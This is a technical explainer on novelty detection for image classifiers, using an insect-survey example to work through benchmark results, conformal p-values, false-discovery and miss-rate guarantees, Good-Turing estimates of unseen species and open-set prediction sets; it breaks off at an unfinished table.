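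Newer results on the same data are better, but the hard cases remain unsolved. Lee and Kang's detector with no fitted settings averages 89.1% over the five ImageNet sets, with near and far novelty combined. On NINCO alone, Pasarkar and Dieng's best detector missed nearly half of the images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in how detectors' ranks change. They varied the network, the training method and the list of known categories, and used a vision-language model to sort novel datasets into near, middle and far groups. The grouping depends on the known categories, so photographs of house numbers were in the middle group for a network trained on CIFAR but in the far group for one trained on Tiny ImageNet. They ranked detectors by how well each separated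 a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones, and counted statistically indistinguishable detectors as tied.

On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between categories did best when the new categories were similar to the training categories. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the new categories became less similar. On transformers, a newer type of network, the best-performing scores were mostly those that reconstruct an image's features from the main patterns in the training data and measure what the reconstruction misses.

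These differences varied with *neural collapse*, the tendency of training to squeeze each category's features into a tight cluster. Scores that use cluster centres or boundaries did better when the clusters were tighter. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of detectors for a type of network that their predictor had not trained on. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. This method needs no novel images from the new network, but the builder still has to choose from the shortlist. Retraining the insect classifier could change which detector works best, so the builder has to repeat the held-back test afterwards.

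### Does a better classifier detect novelty better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on known categories were also better at detecting novel ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 on small datasets. Across different network architectures on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for hard novel categories and 0.63 for easy ones. They also improved an ordinary classifier by training it longer, with more varied images and softened labels. Its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet rose from 57.7% to 82.7%, with novelty still scored by the largest softmax probability. The best specialized method they compared it with scored 79.3%. Part of the apparent progress in novelty detection may therefore have come from better classifier training.

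Their explanation is that a more accurate classifier usually has more trustworthy probabilities, so its low confidence is a better sign of trouble. But this applies only to probabilities for categories in the training data.

Later evidence suggests that the link between accuracy and detection is much less general. Wang and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, found it on small datasets but found the opposite relation on large ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks missed fewer novel images when the detector used the largest softmax share, but this pattern disappeared when they used the best detector for each network. Some of the most accurate networks, which had been pretrained in different ways, were surprisingly poor at detection. In OpenOOD v1.5, transformers with about 81% accuracy had no clear advantage in detection over a convolutional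 network with 76%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe an experiment in which Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of one network, all with the same architecture but trained differently. Average AUROC first rose with accuracy, then fell slightly for training methods that gained accuracy by means such as blending images. For models that combine images and text, *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that the link between accuracy and handling novelty holds for classifiers but not for object detectors, which must also locate each object. The most accurate object detector in that test was the worst at handling novelty.

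Improving the insect classifier is still worthwhile, since most of the survey's wrong names come from mistaking one listed species for another. But an assessor shouldn't accept higher accuracy in place of a new test on held-back species.

### Count categories, not photographs

Suppose the detector passes the test on all 30 held-back species. The laboratory first has to define a pass, for example as a miss rate of no more than 20% for that species. Let q be the share of all novel species that the detector would fail. If the laboratory drew its 30 species at random from a much larger number, the chance of drawing none that fail is (1 − q)^30. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%:

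(1 − q)^30 = 0.05
q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The detector could therefore still fail on up to about 9.5% of novel species. As with specimens, lowering the limit below 5% takes 59 species without a failure, and below 1% takes 299. If the detector fails on one of the 30 species, the limit rises to about 14.9%.

The calculation doesn't use the number of photographs. More photographs of a species show more precisely how the detector handles that species, but not how it will handle the next one. If the detector tends to catch nearly all of a species or nearly none of it, as it did with the fur seals, photographs of the same species are not independent trials. Treating 100 photographs of each species, with no misses at all, as 3,000 independent trials would then give an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate, which is far too low.

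Survey statistics has a standard correction for the cases in between. If there are m photographs of each species, and the detector's results on photographs of the same species have correlation ρ, then N photographs carry about as much information as N/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 photographs are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. The same caution applies to large benchmarks. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), but they come from 637 categories.

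The 9.5% limit applies to the share of species that fail, and those species could make up a larger share of specimens. They might include the most common unlisted insect in the lake, which could account for half of the novel specimens. To put a limit on the share of specimens that belong to failing species, the laboratory would have to draw species in proportion to how often they turn up.

Either kind of random draw requires a complete list of the novel species that might appear, which hardly anyone has. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't choose NINCO's categories at random, because there is no way to sample from everything a classifier might be shown. A laboratory can draw at random from the species it has photographs of, but those are probably more common and easier to identify than the rest. A regional checklist would be a better source if museums can supply specimens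 that still look like fresh ones, though it would leave out undescribed species. According to Chiranjeevi and colleagues, Open-Insect's novel species are selected by geography, and a separate test set contains species that probably haven't been described yet. This is closer to a real survey than a random split of the known list, although it isn't a random sample of what another survey will find.

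The Finnish lake data come closer still, because nobody selected the 24 categories that appeared in 2022 and were missing from 2021. Even if those 24 were a random draw and a detector passed on every one, the upper limit on the share of failing categories would be 11.7%. The 24 categories average only three specimens each, too few to tell whether the detector passes on any one category.

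## Setting the alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee

A test on held-back species shows how well a detector works on those species, but the survey team still has to choose the novelty score at which the system raises an alarm. Photographs of listed species are enough to choose a threshold that limits false alarms. Limiting misses also requires a *field sample*, a set of unlabelled photographs from actual use, and this sample usually has to be very large.

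### Limiting false alarms

The laboratory sets aside n labelled photographs of listed insects, the *calibration set*, and keeps them out of training. It computes a novelty score for each. A new insect then gets a *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. The system raises an alarm when p is at most an *error level* α the laboratory has chosen, such as 5%.

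Suppose the new insect belongs to a listed category and is *exchangeable* with the calibration insects, meaning that the joint distribution of the data doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. The new insect's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing among the 50 highest and raising a false alarm. This holds for any score, good or bad. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove guarantees of this kind for any predictive model and any sample size in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The essential assumption is exchangeability.

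An assessor should therefore ask where the calibration photographs came from. If the network trained on them, they will score as more familiar than new photographs of the same species, and the survey's false alarm rate will probably exceed 5%. The same can happen if the surveyed insects come from a different lake than the calibration photographs, or if an odd-looking listed species is common in the surveyed lake but rare in the calibration set.

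### The luck of one calibration set

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new insects, a property called *marginal validity*. But a laboratory usually draws one calibration set and keeps using it. If that set happens to contain few odd-looking mayflies, the threshold will be too low, and the rate will stay above 5% until the laboratory replaces the set.

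The size of this effect depends only on n and α, provided the draws are independent and no scores tie. With 99 calibration photographs and α = 5%, about one laboratory in 40 would have a true false alarm rate above 10%. With 999 photographs, about 95% of laboratories would have a true rate between 3.7% and 6.4%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, adjust the p-values to give them *calibration-conditional validity*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the actual false alarm rate is at most α, for every α at once. If the laboratory needs only one threshold, a small adjustment is enough. With 999 calibration photographs, raising an alarm at p ≤ 0.039 instead of 0.05 gives 95% confidence that the actual rate is at most 5%. The same mathematics gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate of any finished detector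 at every threshold, which is useful to an assessor who receives only its raw scores.

### Many insects at once

Even when the false alarm rate is low, a taxonomist can waste most of their time on false alarms. In the earlier example with π = 1%, a 5% false alarm rate meant that only 14% of alarms were genuine. The survey can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false.

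The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of m insects, the laboratory finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. It then raises an alarm for the k insects with the smallest p-values. For example, suppose 60 of 1,000 insects have p-values of 0.006 or less. If all 1,000 belonged to listed species, about six would have p-values that small by chance, so at most about 10% of the 60 alarms should be false.

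The p-values in a batch aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration set, and an unlucky set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds on average under this kind of dependence, but it invalidates some other tests. For example, researchers surveying a lake might test whether it contains any unlisted species by combining the p-values into one statistic with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool evidence. In large samples with three times as many field images as calibration images, this test gives a false positive 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Bates and colleagues supply a correction.

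The false discovery rate is also an average over repeated surveys, so the share of false alarms in one survey can be much higher. The guarantee also lapses if the scientist sees too few alarms and then relaxes α. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) address both problems in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. For listed insects, the joint distribution of the p-values depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch, so a computer can simulate it with random numbers. They use the simulations to construct a curve that, with a probability of say 90%, stays above the number of false alarms at every threshold. If the curve is at 20 for a threshold that produces 80 alarms, at most a quarter of those alarms are false, with the same 90% confidence. The scientist can compare these bounds at many thresholds before choosing one, and the guarantee still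 holds.

A system that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit on false discoveries, and a small calibration set can leave a system almost unable to raise one. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) calculate the effect of this for 1,000 calibration images, a batch of 1,000 and α = 10%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then can't raise any alarm unless it raises at least ten. A perfect detector finds every novel image in a batch that contains ten, but on average only 3.1% of them in a batch that contains five. At the Finnish survey's novelty rate of 0.4%, a batch of 1,000 insects would contain about four novel ones.

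More calibration photographs solve this problem. The novel insects can trigger the alarms by themselves only if n + 1 is at least 1/(απ), which is 2,500 here. Calibration-conditional guarantees need even more photographs. With 1,000 calibration photographs and δ = 10%, one of the adjustments from Bates and colleagues raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so the minimum number of alarms rises from ten to 46.

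Hennhöfer and Preisach show that two detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of novel images they flag at the alarm threshold. A novel image is flagged only if it scores higher than nearly all known images, whereas AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

None of these methods limits how many unlisted insects the system misses. If the novelty score were a random number, the conformal threshold would still keep the false alarm rate at 5%, and the system would miss 95% of unlisted insects. A false discovery rate of 10% means that nine in ten alarms are genuine on average, but any number of unlisted insects could still have raised no alarm.

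### Limiting misses with a field sample

Known images alone can't guarantee a limit on the miss rate without strong assumptions about the novel ones. A field sample contains novel images, and Liu and colleagues found a way to use them without identifying which they are.

Let F(t) be the share of images whose novelty score is t or lower, so that a threshold of t raises no alarm for them. For novel images, F(t) is the miss rate. If a share π of the field sample is novel, then at every threshold:

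F_field = (1 − π) × F_known + π × F_novel

Solving for the miss rate gives:

F_novel = [F_field − (1 − π) × F_known] / π

Suppose π is 10% and the field sample contains 1,000 insects, 900 from listed species and 100 from unlisted ones. At some threshold, 90% of the calibration photographs raise no alarm, so about 810 of the 900 listed insects should raise none either. The laboratory counts 815 insects without an alarm. The extra five must be unlisted, so the miss rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. The formula gives (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.90)/0.1 = 0.05.

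The estimated miss rate comes from a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to error. If F_field were 0.82 instead of 0.815, the estimate would be 10%, and at 0.81 it would be zero. In a random sample of 1,000 insects, the count of 815 would typically vary by about 12 by chance, which moves the estimate by about 12 percentage points.

To set the threshold, the laboratory calculates this estimate at every score that occurs in either set. It then picks the highest score at which the estimated miss rate is at most q, the rate it is willing to accept. The highest such score gives the fewest false alarms.

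Noisy data can make the estimated miss rate fall as the threshold rises, or even become negative, both impossible for a true miss rate. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the estimates with the closest curve that never falls. This raised the detection rate, but in one experiment with simulated data (π = 1% and 10,000 images in each set) it also raised the false alarm rate from about 5% to 50%, so they kept the unadjusted estimates.

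The limit on misses holds even if the detector is poor. If novel and known images got similar scores, the method would stay within the limit by setting the threshold so low that nearly every image raised an alarm.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a calibration set and a field sample of n independent images each, when π is known and the scores vary continuously. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If

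n > ½ × ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − π)/π]²

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the system misses at most q + ε of future novel images.

With ε = δ = 5%, this requires about 315,000 images in each set at π = 10%, and about 35 million at π = 1%. If q is also 5%, the guaranteed detection rate is only 90%. To guarantee the survey's 95%, q and ε must add up to 5%. Setting each to 2.5% takes four times as many images, about 1.26 million in each set at π = 10%.

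The proof uses a 1990 result by Massart. When someone estimates a distribution from n independent draws, the chance that the estimated F is wrong by more than x at any point is at most 2 exp(−2nx²). The formula for F_novel multiplies an error in F_field by 1/π and an error in F_known by (1 − π)/π. If neither curve is ever wrong by more than επ/(2 − π), the error in F_novel is at most:

[1/π + (1 − π)/π] × επ/(2 − π) = ε

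At the required n, each curve is this accurate with probability at least √(1 − δ). The two samples are independent, so both curves are this accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. Massart's result holds for all thresholds at once, so the laboratory can choose the threshold after seeing the data. The required samples are so large because, at π = 10% and ε = 5%, each curve has to be accurate to within 0.26 percentage points at every threshold.

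The Finnish survey had 18,279 test specimens. With that many images in each set, ε would be about 21 percentage points at π = 10%. At the survey's actual novelty rate of 0.4%, ε would exceed 100%, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, adds an upper limit on the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold. Getting both guarantees with 95% confidence takes about 366,000 images in each set instead of 315,000. The second guarantee limits how high the false alarm rate may be, but doesn't make it low. If the survey requires 95% detection and at most 10% false alarms, there may be no threshold that achieves both, in which case it needs a better detector.

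They also ask how to divide a fixed number of images between the calibration set and the field sample. At low novelty rates the best division is nearly equal, with about 52% in the field sample at π = 10%. This is inconvenient for a laboratory, because field photographs are easy to collect but an expert has to identify the calibration photographs. Collecting more field photographs can't make up for a shortage of identified ones. With 10,000 calibration images and an unlimited field sample, ε at π = 10% would still be about 12 percentage points.

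### What the experiments found

The theorem requires more data than the method usually needs. Liu and colleagues generated artificial data with nine measurements per object, and novel objects differed from known ones on three or four of them. They used an Isolation Forest as the detector, which scores an object by how few random splits separate it from the rest. They aimed for 95% detection and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives average detection rates.

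| Novelty rate | 100 images in each set | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

With 10,000 images at π = 10%, the method reached an accuracy for which the theorem would require 862,000 images. But it fell short of its target when novel objects were rare. At π = 1%, a field sample of 100 contains one novel object on average, and even 10,000 images weren't quite enough. The rule tends to err in the dangerous direction, missing too many novel objects, because it picks the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is acceptable, and that estimate can be too low by chance.

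They also used six datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of standard test data. False alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% in the 2018 version, depending on the dataset and on π, and from 0.06% to 85% in the revised experiments of 2022. Detection came close to 95% on the largest datasets and fell below it on some smaller ones. The Isolation Forest did very badly on one dataset, Covertype, even with the true π. Scores from a classifier trained to tell the calibration set from the field sample worked better there.

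The two image datasets are closer to the insect survey. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the known categories were 1, 3 and 7. For Tiny ImageNet, 200 categories were known and 800 were novel, and the novelty score came from the largest softmax probability. Each set had about 10,000 images, and the target was again 95% detection. Some runs used a value for π that was deliberately set too high.

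| Dataset | True π | π given to the method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 10% | 97.1% | 40.4% |
| MNIST | 10% | 10.8% | 98.4% | 47.7% |
| MNIST | 40% | 40% | 95.7% | 33.4% |
| MNIST | 40% | 40.8% | 98.7% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 10% | 90.2% | 62.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 10.8% | 92.3% | 66.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 40% | 94.8% | 66.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 40.8% | 96.4% | 71.4% |

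The method mostly kept misses near the target, but it raised many false alarms. In a survey of 10,000 insects with π = 10%, the Tiny ImageNet rates would produce about 5,600 false alarms and 900 correct ones, so the taxonomist would have to check nearly two thirds of the catch. A better novelty score than the largest softmax share should reduce the number of false alarms.

Overstating π is safe but increases false alarms. On the UCI datasets in the 2018 version, overstating it by up to one percentage point raised detection by 1 to 5 points and false alarms by as much as 34 points. In the earlier example, where F_known = 0.90 and F_field = 0.815, the true π of 10% gives a miss rate of 5%. If the laboratory believes π is 12%, the formula gives 19%, so the laboratory lowers the threshold unnecessarily and gets more false alarms.

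Understating π is dangerous. If the laboratory believes that π is 9%, the formula gives a miss rate of −4%. This counts as excellent under the rule, so the search continues to an even higher threshold, which will miss more insects than the laboratory intended.

### An upper limit on the novelty rate

Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the laboratory knows only an upper limit on π, as long as known images are at least as likely as field images to score below any given threshold. Most reasonable detectors meet this condition, but a detector could fail it by scoring some unlisted species as more typical than the listed ones.

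The scores alone can't supply the upper limit. For example, one lake might have 10% unlisted insects, all of which look strange, while another has 20%, half of which look exactly like listed species. Both lakes would produce the same distribution of scores. A threshold that catches every strange-looking insect would miss no unlisted insects in the first lake. In the second, it would miss the half that look like listed species, except for any it flags along with listed insects as false alarms.

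 With a false alarm rate of 10%, for example, it would miss 45% of the unlisted insects there.

Liu and colleagues tested nine ways to estimate π from unlabelled data. Most became more accurate as the samples grew, but some tended to underestimate π, and their own estimator was far too low on Covertype. They know of no method that gives a useful upper limit on π in this setting without further assumptions, and they cite a proof that none exists for a wide class of distributions. In practice, the limit has to come from expert knowledge, past surveys, or inspecting part of the field sample.

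Inspecting a sample may make the rest of the method unnecessary. An expert who identifies a random sample of field insects to estimate π also learns which of them are unlisted, and the laboratory can set the threshold directly from the unlisted insects' scores. If π is 10%, about 590 identifications should yield 59 unlisted insects. If the system raises an alarm for every score at or above the lowest score among those 59, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of unlisted insects. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires 1.26 million images in each set for the same guarantee.

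The lowest of 59 scores may be very low and cause many false alarms, so a laboratory would do well to identify more insects so that it can ignore a few of the lowest scores. Even so, a survey with access to taxonomists should probably use their time for these identifications. The unlabelled method makes more sense when nobody can identify the objects afterwards or when each identification is expensive.

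### If the novel species change

The guarantee still holds if the novelty rate changes, but not if the mix of novel species changes, because F_novel describes only the novel images in the field sample. A laboratory can therefore set the threshold with a field sample from a place where unlisted insects are unusually common. Raising π from 1% to 10% this way reduces the required sample from 35 million to 315,000. The sample must still contain the same mix of unlisted species as the lakes where the survey will use the threshold.

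A change in the mix of species can break the guarantee even if no new species appears. Suppose 90% of the unlisted insects belong to a beetle species that the system detects 99% of the time, and 10% to a mayfly species that it detects 60% of the time. The overall detection rate is 95.1%. If the two species are equally common the following year, the rate drops to 79.5%. A species that arrives after the laboratory has collected its field sample could have any detection rate.

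Setting the threshold from identified insects has the same weakness, but the laboratory could at least report a detection rate for each common species, rather than only the average rate it can get from unlabelled data.

The samples must also consist of independent draws, which insects from the same net usually are not.

Liu and colleagues consider a fixed distribution of novel images an appropriate assumption for the insect survey, but not for settings where an adversary chooses the images.

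### If the known species change

The subtraction also assumes that listed insects get the same scores in the field as in the calibration set, and even a small difference can cause a large error in the estimated miss rate. In the earlier example, 90% of calibration photographs scored below the threshold, and the estimated miss rate was 5%. Suppose that the listed insects in the lake look slightly stranger than those in the calibration photographs, perhaps because of the stronger ethanol, and only 88% of them score below the threshold. The true miss rate is then (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.88)/0.1, or 23%. The 5% estimate is too low because it counts some alarms on listed insects as detections of unlisted ones.

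A partial remedy, for false alarms only, is to weight the calibration scores by how much more common each kind of listed insect is in the lake than in the calibration set, if the laboratory knows this. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that novel images can then get small p-values only if the highest-scoring calibration images don't carry too much weight.

In *Birds of an Odd Feather*, Wald and Saria study the harder problem of detecting a novel category while the known ones are changing. Their motivating example is a Michigan hospital that had to turn off its sepsis-prediction tool early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after patients with a new disease arrived and the mix of other patients changed. They prove that for any learning method, there is a case of this problem in which the method's expected error rate is at least 50% even though a perfect detector exists.

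Their own method trains a classifier to flag as many field images as possible while flagging no more than a small share of the old known images. It relies on an assumption they call the *scarcity of unicorns*, which is that kinds of image that were rare among the old known data do not become common among the known images in the field. This is much weaker than requiring the known images to stay the same. The survey could have twice or half as many mayflies as last year without violating it.

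Some natural changes would violate it. If a flood left many listed mayflies without tails, and such specimens were rare in the old photographs, the classifier could take them for a new species. The user also has to choose what share of old images the classifier may flag. This share should be close to an ideal detector's false alarm rate, which nobody knows in advance. Finally, Wald and Saria aim for a low overall error rate, which is possible even with a high miss rate when π is small, so a survey using their method would still need to check its miss rate separately.

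## Estimating how often new categories will appear

The mixture method for limiting misses needs a value for the novelty rate π. Unlabelled scores can't provide one, but a random sample of specimens can if experts have identified every specimen in it. The number of species that appear only once in the sample gives an estimate of the probability that the next specimen belongs to a species not in the sample.

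### Counting the species seen once

Suppose experts identify 2,000 specimens from one river. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next specimen belongs to a species absent from those 2,000. Nobody can count absent species, but the laboratory can imitate the situation by setting one specimen aside and checking whether its species occurs among the other 1,999. It doesn't if, and only if, the species occurs exactly once in the whole sample. If the laboratory repeats this for every specimen and finds 40 species that occur once, then 40 of the 2,000 specimens would have been new:

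missing mass ≈ M_1/n = 40/2,000 = 2%

Here M_1 is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the sample size. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which dates from 1953. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving out one observation at a time gives exactly the same estimate. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the estimate is too high on average, but by less than 1/n. For this river, that is less than 0.05 percentage points.

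Random error matters more. The results of Feldman and colleagues imply a mean squared error of at most 3.5/n for independent draws, whatever the mix of species. With 2,000 specimens, the typical error could therefore be as large as 4.2 percentage points, twice the estimate, though the actual error is usually much smaller. A rougher calculation, which treats the counts of different species as independent, gives a typical error of √(M_1 + 2M_2)/n, where M_2 is the number of species seen exactly twice. If M_2 is 15, this is about 0.4 points, so the missing mass is probably between 1.2% and 2.8%.

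There may still be unseen species when the estimate is zero, which happens when no species appears exactly once in the sample. A species that makes up 0.1% of the river's insects has a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,000.

The missing mass equals π only if the classifier's list includes every species in the sample. A laboratory might leave out the 40 species that it has photographed only once, because one photograph is too few to train on. The same leave-one-out argument estimates the total share of all species seen exactly k times as (k + 1)M_{k+1}/n. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) proves that the worst-case mean squared error of this estimate is also of order 1/n. For species seen once, the estimate is 2 × 15/2,000, or 1.5%, so leaving them off the list raises π from 2% to about 3.5%. If the laboratory leaves out a more common species, that species' share of the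 sample is a good enough estimate of its true share.

An assessor should ask how the laboratory assembled the sample. Builders often discard categories with few photographs, which removes all the species seen once and makes the estimate zero. A museum collection with ten specimens of every species also gives an estimate of zero. A single misidentification can create a species that seems to occur once. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, describe how errors in DNA sequencing create large numbers of spurious rare categories. If 10 of the 40 species seen once were mistakes, the estimate should have been 1.5%. Recording a rare species as a common one makes the estimate too low.

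### Why ordinary prediction sets leave out new species

Conformal methods can also produce a *prediction set*, a list of names that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In a common version, the score of a calibration photograph is 1 minus the softmax share of its correct name. With 999 calibration photographs and an error level of 10%, the laboratory uses the 900th smallest score as its limit. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every name with a share of at least 15%. If the classifier gives 60% to one mayfly, 30% to another and 10% to a stonefly, the set contains only the two mayflies.

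An exchangeable image's correct name has a 90% chance of scoring within this limit, and therefore of being in the set, by the same ranking argument used to limit false alarms.

This argument assumes that the correct name was available to include. A specimen of a new species can't have its correct name in the set, however many names the set contains. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, calculate the damage. Let P be the probability that the next label is new, and let *coverage* be the probability that the set contains the correct label. If no scores tie:

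1 − α − P ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + min{1/(n + 1), α − P}

Coverage can therefore fall short of the intended level by as much as P. The loss is smaller if the new specimens would have been among the 10% of errors anyway, which is likely when they get very poor scores. In the river, where P is about 2%, coverage would be between 88% and roughly 90%.

The loss of coverage can be much larger when new labels are common. Xie and colleagues give the example of a *Dirichlet process*, a standard model with infinitely many possible labels. After n observations, the next label is new with probability θ/(θ + n), where the constant θ controls how varied the labels are. With θ = 100 and n = 100, half of the next labels are new, so a prediction set with a nominal coverage of 90% has an actual coverage of at most 50%, even though the data are exchangeable.

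### Testing whether a species is new

The remedy from Xie and colleagues starts with a test of whether the next specimen could belong to a new species. Its *conformal Good–Turing p-value* is:

p = (M_1 + 1)/(n + 1) = 41/2,001 ≈ 2.05%

This comes from adding the new specimen to the other 2,000. If its species is new, the enlarged sample contains 41 species seen once. Under exchangeability, each of the 2,001 specimens is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last one belongs to one of those 41 species is 41/2,001. More generally, for any level u, the probability that the species is new *and* the p-value is at most u is no more than u. Xie and colleagues prove that no valid, non-random p-value based only on how often labels occur can be smaller.

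This p-value is the same for every image, so it can't distinguish an odd-looking insect from a typical mayfly. A second version uses the image. The laboratory trains a model on photographs of species seen at least twice and gives each image a familiarity score, which is higher when the image resembles those species. It then compares the new image with the 40 specimens whose species occurred once:

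p = (1 + number of those 40 with a familiarity score at least as high)/(n + 1)

If five of the 40 score at least as high as the new image, p is 6/2,001, or 0.3%. The new image then looks more familiar than most specimens of rare species, which is evidence that its species is not new. If all 40 score at least as high, p returns to 41/2,001.

### The joker

Xie and colleagues add a *joker* to the prediction set, a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. A set with the joker counts as correct if the species is new. The set omits the joker only when the test gives enough evidence that the species is not new. When a separate test gives enough evidence that the species is new, the set can contain only the joker. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar label, "Everything Else", for answers that a language model hasn't yet produced.

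The error level α is divided among three possible errors:

| Part of α | Error it limits |
|---|---|
| α_class | The species is already in the data, but its name is missing from the ordinary prediction set |
| α_unseen | The species is new, but the test rules out the joker |
| α_seen | The species is already in the data, but the test rules out all the known names |

The three parts add up to α, so the probability of any error is at most α. If the split is fixed in advance, this bound holds for every sample size and assumes only exchangeability. Setting α_seen to zero prevents the joker from appearing alone, which is sensible when new species are rare.

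The guarantee covers all specimens together, so the system can meet it while missing many specimens of new species. In the river example, suppose the laboratory sets α_class to 9% and α_unseen to 1%. The set omits the joker when p is at most 1%, which happens if no more than 19 of the 40 rare specimens look as familiar as the new one. When a specimen of a new species is ranked by familiarity with the 40 rare ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 41 places, so its set omits the joker 20 times in 41. The system therefore misses about 49% of new-species specimens, but these misses make up only 1% of all specimens. If α_unseen is 2.05% or more, the joker never appears and the system misses every new species without violating the 90% guarantee.

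A laboratory that wants to detect 95% of new-species specimens should set α_unseen to about 5% of the missing mass, so α_unseen is 0.1% here. The set then omits the joker only if at most one of the 40 rare specimens looks as familiar as the new image, and the average miss rate is at most 2/41, or 4.9%. The laboratory can limit misses without any photographs of the new species because exchangeability is a strong assumption about novel images. It implies that a species seen for the first time tomorrow will look like one of the species seen only once so far.

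The 4.9% is an average over possible samples. If each laboratory had 40 rare specimens and the scores behaved like independent draws, about one laboratory in 20 would have a true miss rate above 11%. The joker would also appear for every known insect that looks no more familiar than the second most familiar rare specimen, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many such insects there are.

### Experiments with simulated labels and faces

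Xie and colleagues simulated data from the Dirichlet process with 2,000 labelled examples, three measurements per example and a nominal coverage of 90%. They varied θ from 12 to 1,500, which raised the share of new labels from 0.6% to 43%, and repeated each experiment 50 times with 1,000 test points. The coverage of ordinary prediction sets fell below 90% as new labels became common, while the sets with a joker stayed valid. In one set of runs at θ = 1,000, the sets with a joker were correct for 88 to 92% of labels that had occurred once or never, compared with 33 to 40% for ordinary sets.

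They also tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which each person is a category. They drew 2,000 people at random, kept every picture of them and aimed for 80% coverage. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

| | 2,000 labelled images | 6,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Test images of a new person | 33% | 5% |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Sets that contain the joker | 77% | 18% |
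| Images of new people that get the joker | 92% | 55% |
| Average number of names per set | 1.8 | 1.7 |

If we treat the joker as an alarm, we can work out the false alarm rate from the table. With 2,000 images, the detection rate was 92%, but about 70% of images of known people also raised an alarm. With 6,000 images, the false alarm rate fell to about 16% and the detection rate to 55%. Coverage was 80% in both cases, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how well the system detects new people.

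An alternative is to give an existing open-set classifier an "unknown" category and build ordinary conformal sets from its outputs. The best version had a detection rate of 83% with 6,000 images, but its "unknown" category also included people who appeared only in the calibration set, so listing all the possibilities took nearly seven names per set. Its novelty score was the distance to the nearest training image, which had an AUROC of 95%. The type of score that Xie and colleagues used to decide on the joker had an AUROC of 82%. Xie and colleagues' test accepts any suitable score, so a better one could probably improve detection without affecting the guarantee.

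### Which claims have a proof

These experiments use a version of the method that lacks the full guarantee. It chooses how to split α by cross-validation, trying different splits on parts of the labelled data. It then limits α_unseen to the estimated missing mass and adds any surplus to α_class. This makes the sets smaller, but the joker disappears if cross-validation chooses an α_unseen above 2.05% for the river. In further tests with 8,000 to 30,000 CelebA images, new people were so rare that the joker never appeared.

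Rare species that *are* on the list raise a related problem, because training may use all their photographs, leaving none for calibration. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates a separate threshold for such a category from the weights in the classifier's last layer, which indicate how close it is to competing categories. When the calibration photographs of 300 ImageNet categories were deleted, the method raised coverage for the worst-covered one by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) without making the sets larger on average. That was 42% of the gain available to a method with access to the test labels.

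| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
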